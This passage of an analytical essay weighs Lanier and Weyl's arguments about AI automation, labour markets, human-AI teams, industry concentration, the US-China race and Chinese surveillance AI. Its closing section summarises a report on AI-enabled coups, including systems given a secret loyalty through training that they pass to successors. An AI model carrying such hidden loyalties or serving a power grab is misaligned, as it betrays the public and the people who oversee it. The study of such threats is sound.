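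This swap does harm because labor markets are imperfect. Suppose a worker earns $30 for a task and could earn only $25 for the same time in her next-best job. If a machine does the task for $29, the employer saves $1 and the worker loses $5, so together they are $4 worse off. If the machine does it for $10, the employer saves $20, which would more than cover her loss. In a perfect market she would find another job at $30 and lose nothing. Taxes that fall more heavily on wages than on machines have a similar effect, because they can make a machine cheaper for the employer than a worker even when the machine costs more before tax.

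The reasoning explains why mediocre automation is a bad trade-off, but it is less useful for deciding what to build. A machine that ends up far better than people at a job they now do must first reach human level, and the workers still lose their jobs. Aiming to exceed human performance avoids job losses only where few people do the task for a living.

Siddarth and colleagues use AlphaFold as their model of complementary technology. The DeepMind program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Computers were already better than people at this, and the predictions help researchers who develop medicines. But AlphaFold can also replace some human work, since laboratories find protein shapes through experiments that can take months or years, and a good prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth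 Lab in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. That suggests the program created more laboratory work than it removed, though the busiest laboratories may also have been the quickest to adopt it.

### Displacement and reinstatement

For the economy as a whole, Siddarth and colleagues use a distinction that one of them, Daron Acemoglu, developed with Pascual Restrepo. Displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that workers used to do. Reinstatement occurs when technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect of each on demand for labor in the United States:

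| Period | Displacement, per year | Reinstatement, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

In the first period the two effects almost cancelled out. In the second they left a gap of 0.35% a year, or about 10% over three decades. Productivity growth can offset such a gap, because workers' total pay still rises if output grows faster than their share of it shrinks. But productivity growth also halved, according to the 2021 paper. Siddarth and colleagues also cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation explains 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality.

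Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from the share of each industry's output that went to workers. After allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital, they counted the remaining falls in that share as displacement and the remaining rises as reinstatement. But a dominant company that raised its prices would also lower the workers' share, without automating anything. Siddarth and colleagues name growing market power as one cause of the change, and they concede that the automation of this period did not use the tools now called AI. The figures are good evidence that new technology need not create as much work as it removes, but an engineer cannot use them to determine in advance which kind of technology she is working on.

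Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, reached a similar position, though he saw replacing people as a real possibility. In *The Turing Trap* (2022) he imagined that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every task the ancient Greeks did. Clay pots and carts would have become almost free, but the Greeks would still have had no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most later progress came from doing new things. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

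The trap in Brynjolfsson's title is a loss of bargaining power. Workers augmented by a machine are still needed and can demand a share of what it earns, while those it replaces come to depend on its owners and lack the power to change that. He doesn't oppose automation in general, but thinks researchers, executives and policymakers all have reasons to favor too much of it. American law, for example, taxes labor more heavily than capital. His argument assumes that machines can replace people, and it becomes more pressing as they improve. Lanier and Weyl's preference for augmentation could therefore still be justified if their forecast is wrong.

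### A bicycle for the mind

Before *How AI Fails Us* appeared, Weyl had faced doubts about whether anyone could say clearly which technologies he favored. The doubts arose from an argument about technocracy, which Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, defined as leaving most of government to experts trained in formal methods. He wrote that such methods always leave out things ordinary people know, so designers should make their systems legible, meaning that outsiders can understand them well enough to criticise and reuse them.

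He applied this to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He compared it to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public, when most supporters of democracy would rather not have a dictator. For AI, he recommended institutions that keep any small group or machine from gaining disproportionate power, and software whose goals and likely failures are plain to its users. He acknowledged that nobody could formally define this legibility. One proposed measure of how "obvious" a system is would rate chess as easy to play and ordinary conversation as extremely complicated.

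Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021) that Weyl had merged several separate questions, such as whether experts or the public should decide and whether to rely on rules or judgment. He argued that rules restrict people on purpose. Legislators who draw electoral districts by judgment tend to produce strangely shaped ones that favor their own party, whereas a simple algorithm leaves less room for bias and anyone can inspect it. He thought Weyl's section on AI was so much worse than the rest that it would be kinder to pass over it, but one of his examples is still relevant to AI. A formula for diagnosing psychosis did better than doctors, and doctors who used the formula alongside their own judgment usually did worse than the formula alone.

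In the reply that Alexander published as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew too little about the views of the rationalist community, the online movement that he had criticised and that Alexander belongs to. He also denied being against technology. He said that his career was in designing markets and voting systems, and that the people he admired had built things that work. One was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1968 demonstrated a computer with many features of a modern desktop and described his aim as augmenting human intellect. On AI, Weyl referred Alexander to the Wired essay and to a paper he was writing with Divya Siddarth.

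Steve Jobs later called the computer a bicycle for the mind, because a person on a bicycle travels more efficiently than any animal. A reader commenting on *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, a post about the dispute, used the phrase to state the objection that Alexander's side seemed to be making. The objection was that no firm criterion separates a bicycle for the mind from a replacement for it, so if Weyl can call a complicated auction design a bicycle, Alexander can say the same of a science-fiction AI assistant.

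Weyl answered, in comments that the same post reproduces, partly with a list of contrasting names. He asked whether Alexander saw no difference between the outlook of Engelbart and that of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, or between Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community. He agreed that a more precise definition would be good, but asked whether the lack of one was a reason to stop drawing the distinction. That is a fair question, since people usefully distinguish many things they can't define. But his list sorts inventors, and an inventor's outlook is a poor guide to how a product will affect other people's jobs. One of his comparisons between products also looks weaker now. He invited Alexander to compare the internet with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, to illustrate the difference between useful and misguided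 technology. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on a successor to GPT-3, had 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

There is a further difficulty with sorting products, which is that a true bicycle for the mind can also put people out of work. Suppose a tool makes each worker *A* times as productive and the price of the work falls in proportion. If customers respond with elasticity η, meaning that a 1% lower price leads them to buy about η% more, the number of workers needed changes by the factor

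A^(η − 1)

When productivity doubles, employers need 29% fewer workers if η is 0.5 and 41% more if η is 1.5. The tool is the same in both cases, but customer demand for the work grows more in the second. The economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) describes how cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, yet the number of tellers held up for years because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

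The objection therefore succeeds against sorting technologies into those that replace people and those that augment them, but it is much weaker against sorting uses. Anthropic's *Economic Index* sorts conversations people have with its model, Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over the task, or merely passes error messages back until the work is done, and as augmentation if the user develops the work with the model, checks their own work with it or learns from it. In the first edition, in February 2025, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% automation. In a later edition that year, 77% of the use by businesses that had connected Claude to their own software was automation. The classification is rough, and a model does the sorting, but it provides much of the definition Weyl lacked. It also shows that the same model can be used for both automation and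 augmentation.

### From Copilot to coding agents

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that GitHub and OpenAI introduced in June 2021, is a test case for how long a product praised for augmenting people continues to do so. It originally suggested the next few lines of code to programmers as they typed, and they could accept, change or ignore them. Siddarth and colleagues listed it among approaches that still copy human skills but reject autonomy, and contrasted it with the approach behind GPT-3. The contrast was in the product, since the model inside Copilot was Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code.

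In May 2025 GitHub added an agent to Copilot that takes a written request from a user, such as a bug to fix, works on it in the background, and submits finished changes for review. Other companies' coding tools developed in the same direction. In January 2026 Anthropic told Fortune that AI was writing 70% to 90% of its code. This percentage doesn't show how much people still decide, because it could be the same whether programmers used AI as a tool, specifying each function and reading every line, or handed over the task and approved the changes unread.

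Copilot became much more autonomous without any change in the basic technology, because a model that gets better at predicting the next few lines can be left to work alone for longer. Anyone who had funded Copilot in 2021 as an alternative to autonomous AI would have been funding the early stages of coding agents. Siddarth and colleagues partly anticipated this problem, warning that approaches which reject only competition or only autonomy make a partial break with the AI they criticise. They reserved their full support for work that rejects both. The drawback of this stricter standard is that it also excludes AlphaFold, which they placed among systems that avoid competing with people but remain autonomous.

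### Do people with AI beat AI alone?

Lanier and Weyl also had a practical reason for preferring augmentation. They claimed in their Wired essay that people using AI usually do better than AI alone. If so, a company that replaced its people with AI would make its product worse, which would give it a commercial reason to keep them.

A human partner now has little to add to the best chess programs, though chess once seemed to support augmenting people rather than replacing them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the former world champion Garry Kasparov described a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at directing the machines. Chess programs have since improved enormously, and the best now have ratings roughly 700 points above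 the highest that any person has reached. By the standard formula, a player with that advantage scores 1/(1 + 10^(−700/400)), or about 98% of the available points. The gap is approximate because the ratings come from separate pools of players.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern across many tasks. It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so a *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

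| Human-AI combination compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

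In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. One experiment used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

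If people and AI made mistakes independently, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be wrong only when both were. That person would be right about 88% of the time on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird-watchers came close to this limit. The people judging reviews had slightly more to gain from always choosing correctly, but they ended up less accurate than the AI alone.

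This weakens the essay's claim over time. Whether people add anything depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task, so as AI improves, more tasks will resemble hotel reviews and chess. But the evidence is limited. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and in over 95% of the systems a person took the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance and gave each side the part it did better. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far from statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that people or AI could do only with the other's help, which may be where collaboration matters most.

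Their results also bear on Weyl's wish for legible systems. Giving people an explanation of the AI's advice, or a statement of its confidence, made no significant difference to how well they did with it, so an explanation alone does not seem to help people work better with AI. But Weyl wants legibility so that the public can criticise and change a system, and the experiments did not test that.

Recent studies of language models in medicine have mostly found that people using a model do worse than the model alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who had only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested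 1,298 people in Britain on everyday medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that could use any sources it liked.

This last result is less favorable to AI alone than it looks. The models that worked alone received a complete written description, while the people had to decide which symptoms to mention and often left some out. Real patients always have to describe the problem, so no clinic could reach 94.9% by removing them. But a clinic could remove the doctor between the patient and the model, and the study by Goh and colleagues gives little reason to think diagnoses would get worse.

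### Developers and young workers

Software developers were among the first to use these tools heavily, but even their gains are hard to measure. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided which ones allowed AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but in both cases the true effect could have been zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would have helped most.

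Faster coding also does not lead to an equal gain in finished software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a coding assistant, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced far more code at first, but the increase faded after about two months. Their code remained more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checks, which is likely to slow later work.

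These experiments measure how much AI helps people who already have a job. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) reports an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which one person with AI did at least as well on product-development problems as two people without it. That is augmentation for the person using AI, but a manager could also read it as a reason to hire one person instead of two.

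*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found signs of this in American payroll records covering millions of workers. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where, by Anthropic's classification, people used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they used it mainly to augment their work. This is the best evidence so far that the distinction matters for employment and that researchers can measure it without waiting thirty years for labor's share to change.

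Other changes around the same time could explain the pattern. American interest rates rose from near zero to over 5% in 2022 and 2023, technology companies were reversing a pandemic hiring boom, and a tax change that took effect in 2022 made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company in the same month, which removes effects that were equal across a company's workers. The pattern also remained when they left out technology firms. But if high interest rates led companies to cancel software projects in particular, young programmers would lose out even within a company that was otherwise hiring.

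Other data show smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records up to 2024, and found no effect on average earnings or hours larger than 1%. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic (2026), in *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than before to start a job in an exposed occupation, a barely statistically significant result. These findings are compatible with Brynjolfsson's, because averages over all workers can hide a fall in first jobs, and a graduate whom nobody hires may go back to university or take other work without counting as unemployed.

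If AI is the cause, the same tool is augmenting experienced workers and replacing beginners. This is a problem for teams of people and AI, because their advantage depends on people who can tell when the software is wrong, and most of those people learned to do so in junior jobs. An employer that stops hiring juniors saves their wages immediately, while the whole industry bears the later shortage of experienced staff, so no single employer has much reason to keep training beginners.

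## Whether the idea of AI concentrates power

When a company buys software instead of hiring a beginner, the money it would have paid the beginner goes partly to the software's maker and partly to whoever owns the computers. Lanier and Weyl's fourth claim is that belief in autonomous AI drives this transfer, and that power over decisions moves with the money. The claim requires that the industry is concentrated and, much harder to show, that this belief is a cause of the concentration.

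### From belief to concentration

Siddarth and colleagues give the fullest account of how a belief could concentrate power. They start from the laboratories' commitment to building autonomous systems that compete with humans. If people judge a system by how well it does without human help, a developer gets more credit by putting more resources "inside the box" and involving fewer people. A machine that needs a thousand experts looks less autonomous than one that needs ten. The pursuit of autonomy therefore leaves a few people in charge of a growing amount of money and equipment.

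The people who supplied the data get no wage or share, so the system's earnings go to the owners of the model and the computers. Two stories about the future make this arrangement look reasonable. In the hopeful one, a small, well-funded group achieves something spectacular that benefits everyone. In the frightening one, the technology could destroy humanity unless a small, careful group keeps tight control of it. Siddarth and colleagues point out that both stories end with a few people in control. Talk of a race adds urgency by making it seem that spreading the money more widely or waiting for public consent would let China win.

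Some people who want AGI expect the same result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that AI would shift power from labor to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. He proposed taxing large companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult. Siddarth and colleagues reply that such promises aren't credible from companies that do little about the balance of power while building their systems. They also cite evidence that companies with market power raise prices when poorer customers receive cash, so those customers lose part of the gain.

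The 2021 paper ends this line of argument by rewriting OpenAI's mission as "universal central planning" for everyone's benefit. Soviet planners never had the control they claimed, because they knew too little about local conditions, and in practice people lower down made many of the decisions. Central planning can still concentrate power even when it fails, because Soviet planners who could not run the economy well could still stop other people from trying.

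### Capital per employee

To show how far centralization had gone, Siddarth and colleagues divided Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI by OpenAI's staff of about 150, which gives $6.7 million per employee. They wrote that this was roughly equal to Soviet investment in 1975 per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency.

OpenAI's finances have changed greatly since then. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed a funding round with $122 billion in committed capital. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) says that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Ten days before the announcement, Tetley (2026) reported in Fortune, citing the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, that the company had about 4,500 staff and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year.

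| Basis | Capital | Staff | Capital per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 paper's figures | $1 billion | 150 | $6.7 million |
| Whole 2026 round, staff in March | $122 billion | 4,500 | $27.1 million |
| Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion | $87 billion | 4,500 | $19.3 million |
| Whole round, staff planned for the end of 2026 | $122 billion | 8,000 | $15.3 million |
| Without the conditional part, planned staff | $87 billion | 8,000 | $10.9 million |

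American consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter between the two dates, which would lift the first figure to about $8.5 million. Capital per employee has therefore risen by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.2 in real terms. The rise is smaller than the headlines suggest because the staff grew about thirtyfold. OpenAI hired people as fast as it could afford them, which fits poorly with the mechanism in the 2021 paper, under which developers keep their teams small in order to claim autonomy.

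The Soviet half of the comparison is also shaky, and Siddarth and colleagues don't give the figures behind it. Soviet statistics put capital investment in 1975 at roughly 110 billion roubles, or about $150 billion at the official exchange rate. At $6.7 million each, that would take about 22,000 planners. Gosplan's Moscow headquarters had a few thousand, so the ratios seem to match only if one also counts research institutes and regional offices. Even if the ratios match, Gosplan planned most of a superpower's investment, while $122 billion is about 0.4% of annual US output.

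Capital per employee is a poor measure of power. A better one is how many people can decide how the money is used. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has around 700 staff and manages roughly $2 trillion, nearly $3 billion per employee, but people don't think of it as a dictatorship because it holds small stakes in thousands of companies that it doesn't run.

By that standard Anthropic is a clearer example than OpenAI. It filed to go public in October 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, its seven co-founders will vote among themselves on how to use a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, including the election of some directors. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The company has committed to spend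 more than $500 billion on computing with six partners over a decade, or about $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count. A handful of people will therefore have a lasting say over more money than most governments invest.

### How concentrated the industry is

Venture capital is concentrated in AI, and much of it goes to a few companies. In 2020, according to the figures Siddarth and colleagues cite, AI received a little over 14% of the world's venture capital. AlgeriaTech's *The Largest Private Round in History*, which lists the data company Crunchbase among its sources, puts the share in early 2026 at 81%, with 65% going to just four companies. OpenAI's round alone was about two-fifths of the $300 billion that start-ups raised that quarter, which inflates the figure, but the other three companies still took about two-fifths of the rest. OpenAI's rounds have also grown quickly, from $6.6 billion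 in October 2024 to $40 billion in March 2025 and $122 billion in early 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

Ownership of AI supercomputers is moving in the same direction. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of about 500 of them. Companies' share of the listed computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share owned by universities and governments fell. About three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, so these shares are rough.

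The laboratories depend on these owners. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised, and Amazon and Nvidia also sell the computing power it needs. According to Daily Sabah, Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to add up to $20 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and will receive about $114.5 billion from it.

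So far, the owners of the computers have profited more than the companies that make the models, as Lanier and Weyl would expect. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Its widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from a rise in the value of bonds that convert into its shares.

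But the leading position hasn't been secure. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had revenue of $41 million in 2023, yet it now competes with OpenAI on nearly equal terms. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on access to language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Competition authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, and in the United States they consider a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. These three companies alone contribute about 2,700 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025, so the market stayed about as concentrated as before.

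The best evidence against lasting concentration is the supply of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they were about a year behind the best closed models, and in October 2025 it put the average lag at around three months. METR finds that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 4.7 months. At that rate, a three-month lag means that open models can complete tasks about 64% as long as the best closed models can (2^(−3/4.7) ≈ 0.64), a difference many users would not notice.

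Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open models. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 for anyone to use and estimated that computing for the final training run of the underlying model cost under $6 million. That figure leaves out a lot, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that only a few American companies can afford to compete. However, a company can stop publishing its weights, and running a large model for millions of people still takes many chips. DeepSeek has also begun to need large amounts of outside money. It was close to a $12 billion funding round in October, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

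On this evidence, access to capable models is fairly wide, but control of capital and computing power is concentrated. The essay is mainly concerned with the latter, so it is largely right about the facts of concentration.

### Ideas or economies of scale

The obvious rival explanation is that AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. If training a model costs *F* and each answer costs *c* to produce, then with *q* answers the average cost of an answer is

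F/q + c

Suppose the fixed cost *F* is $1 billion and the cost per answer *c* is 0.2 cents. A company that supplies a trillion answers pays 0.3 cents for each. A rival that supplies ten billion answers with the same model pays 10.2 cents each, 34 times as much. The larger company can undercut the smaller one whatever either company believes about machine intelligence.

A growing market doesn't necessarily make room for more companies. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Where companies can improve a product by spending more before they sell it, the leaders respond to market growth by raising that spending, and smaller firms can't keep up. AI fits this description well. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error is proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.05,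 so ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The gain is regular enough for a company to plan on, but each further 11% cut costs ten times as much as the last.

In March, OpenAI called durable access to computing power its strategic advantage. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists "compute, distribution, and capital" as what the company needs to meet demand. The list fits Lanier and Weyl's complaint because it leaves out the people whose work went into the models.

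Siddarth and colleagues considered the related objection that capitalism, not the idea of AI, is to blame. They reply that social media platforms train their software to maximize clicks and time spent, which correlate poorly with a customer's long-term value to the company. A company that cared only about profit would choose better targets, they argue, so the habit of turning every problem into a number to optimize must come from somewhere else. They add that the cryptocurrency business is at least as capitalist and has done different kinds of harm, such as speculative attacks and hacking. But managers chose bad targets long before AI. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for because the bank had set them sales quotas. The reply shows that companies misjudge their own interests, but it falls well short of showing that a belief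 in autonomous machines is the cause.

Other industries with high fixed costs offer one kind of evidence that could separate the two explanations. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the great majority of the most advanced chips. No one described chip factories as independent minds, so economies of scale are evidently enough to produce an industry this concentrated.

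Investors' expectations can also change while costs stay the same. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion after investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure could last, according to Nairametrics. Over a single week, some investors lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports. The cost of training a model did not change that week. The amount of money in the industry therefore depends heavily on what investors expect. But these investors were asking whether data centers would earn a return, a question they could also have asked about railways.

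The evidence on control within companies favors Lanier and Weyl most. Economies of scale explain why a company has to be large, but not why seven people should control it. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic has said that it needs to concentrate control and capital in fewer hands to reduce the risks of AI. The company is using the frightening story from the 2021 paper to justify how it distributes votes. But Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of the votes at Meta since long before the company talked about superintelligence, and Google's founders also have special shares. Founders tend to like control and find reasons for keeping it, so the idea of dangerous AI may matter more for persuading investors and regulators to accept the arrangement than for making founders want it.

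A decisive test would compare start-ups with similar costs, customers and growth, some of which promise to replace workers and some to help them. If investors consistently valued the first group more highly than its later profits justified, the belief that AI will replace workers would explain the excess. No published study seems to have made this comparison, although venture capital records might allow it.

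The most likely explanation is that scale would have produced a few large companies in any case, and belief in AGI has made the investments larger and earlier. If scale is the main cause, a government that wants to spread power more widely would do better to enforce competition law, give researchers access to publicly owned computers, or require the owners of computing power to serve rival developers on equal terms than to try to change investors' minds about AGI.

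### The race with China

Lanier and Weyl warned that an AI-driven cold war would push both sides toward a techno-authoritarian elite. Siddarth and colleagues went further and called the competition false, because the United States and China would be racing to build the same centralized system. They argued that the race would also weaken safety, ethics and privacy on both sides.

American politics since then supports part of this. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, which the 2021 paper had warned about in almost the same words. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies had no fair-use right to copyrighted work. The 2020 essay had described the same argument being made about privacy, as a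 luxury the West had to give up, and OpenAI applied it to the consent of authors.

Fear of China has also been used to argue for spreading the technology. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, partly so that other countries will build on them instead of Chinese ones. The Chinese state had not chosen DeepSeek as its champion before the company's models became famous. Rivalry has given governments a reason to help their own companies, but it has also prevented any single company or country from keeping the technology to itself.

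The similarity of two programmes also doesn't make the race between them false. The United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear weapons in secret, through centralized projects, and most people in Western Europe still cared which was stronger. Two states can run the same software under different courts, newspapers and elections. The stronger form of the argument is that the race may damage those institutions. Evidence for that would have to come from changes in the law, such as weaker privacy rules or fewer rights for authors.

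### AI and authoritarian government

Lanier and Weyl wrote that the Chinese Communist Party would naturally find AI "a welcome technological formulation of its own ideology". The best study of what the Party gains from AI, *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), concerns a working technology, facial recognition. It combined records of local unrest in China with records of government purchases and of the software that AI companies registered. According to ScienceBlog, the data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts between 2013 and 2019.

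Beraja and colleagues found that places that had unrest bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the following quarter. These places might have bought the software anyway, so the researchers also estimated the effect of unrest using the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but has no other obvious link to police budgets. The result was similar.

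They then tested whether the software reduced unrest. Officials buy the most where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places would mislead. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and found that it led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference.

The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. These included products for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI companies did worse as a result.

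The study supports Lanier and Weyl's fear that AI and authoritarian rule can strengthen each other, but it contradicts other things they wrote. Lanier and Weyl expected an AI race to stifle innovation on both sides. They also expected that authoritarian governments would have to give citizens a part in creating technology, which would weaken those governments' hold on power. In the case studied, the regime became more secure and the companies more productive. Lanier and Weyl also thought that China owed its advantage more to its workforce of data labellers than to surveillance. An earlier paper by three members of the same team found that companies with access to government data went on to develop more commercial AI, which is close to the "usual narrative" that the essay rejected.

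Police agencies that bought the software later hired fewer officers and moved toward more skilled desk jobs using it. In Lanier and Weyl's terms, much of this is augmentation. The police did not need autonomous machines or a belief in them. Technology that makes people more capable also makes secret police more capable, so a preference for augmentation does not by itself protect democracy.

The study is limited because it counts unrest from news reports, which Chinese censors affect, and counts software products without judging their quality. Beraja and colleagues state that AI is neither the main source of China's stability nor mainly a product of repression. In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), they found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They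 found no such pattern in those countries' purchases of AI from the United States.

The Party has been much less welcoming to language models. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots in China to uphold "core socialist values", and developers must register them and undergo a security assessment. A system that will discuss anything with anyone is a risk to a government that controls what people may say. The Party seems to judge technologies by whether they help or threaten its control, so a shared ideology of AI is not needed to explain its choices.

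Taiwan is the essay's example of the alternative, but the evidence for it is weaker than Lanier and Weyl suggest. They wrote that almost half the population had joined a national platform for governing and sharing data, but gave no source. The figure probably refers to Join, a government website for petitions and consultations. Officials credited it with over 10 million visitors in a population of 23 million, but visiting a website is much less than governing data. The better-known vTaiwan, where citizens debated new laws, had about 200,000 participants. The essay's figure of 49 Covid cases was accurate the week it appeared, and Taiwan ended 2020 with about 800 cases and seven deaths, one of the best records in the world. Volunteers helped by making online maps of which pharmacies had masks, among other things. But officials had also begun screening arrivals from Wuhan at the end of December,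 linked health-insurance records to immigration records, and used phone signals to check that people stayed in quarantine. In these measures, a central government used personal data, though voters could remove that government. Taiwan's response shows that a democracy can use data well in an emergency, but it provides little evidence about whether citizens' data platforms could compete with large AI companies.

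### The same worry from the opposite premise

People who expect autonomous AI to succeed can fear concentrated power even more. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize a country, or stay in office illegally, has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and they can refuse. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, this protection would disappear.

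Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could concentrate power. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone with access to the training process could give the systems a secret loyalty, and systems that build their successors might pass it on. Or a few people could have sole use of systems with extraordinary skill in weapons design, hacking, strategy or persuasion, and run many copies to get the equivalent of an enormous expert staff.

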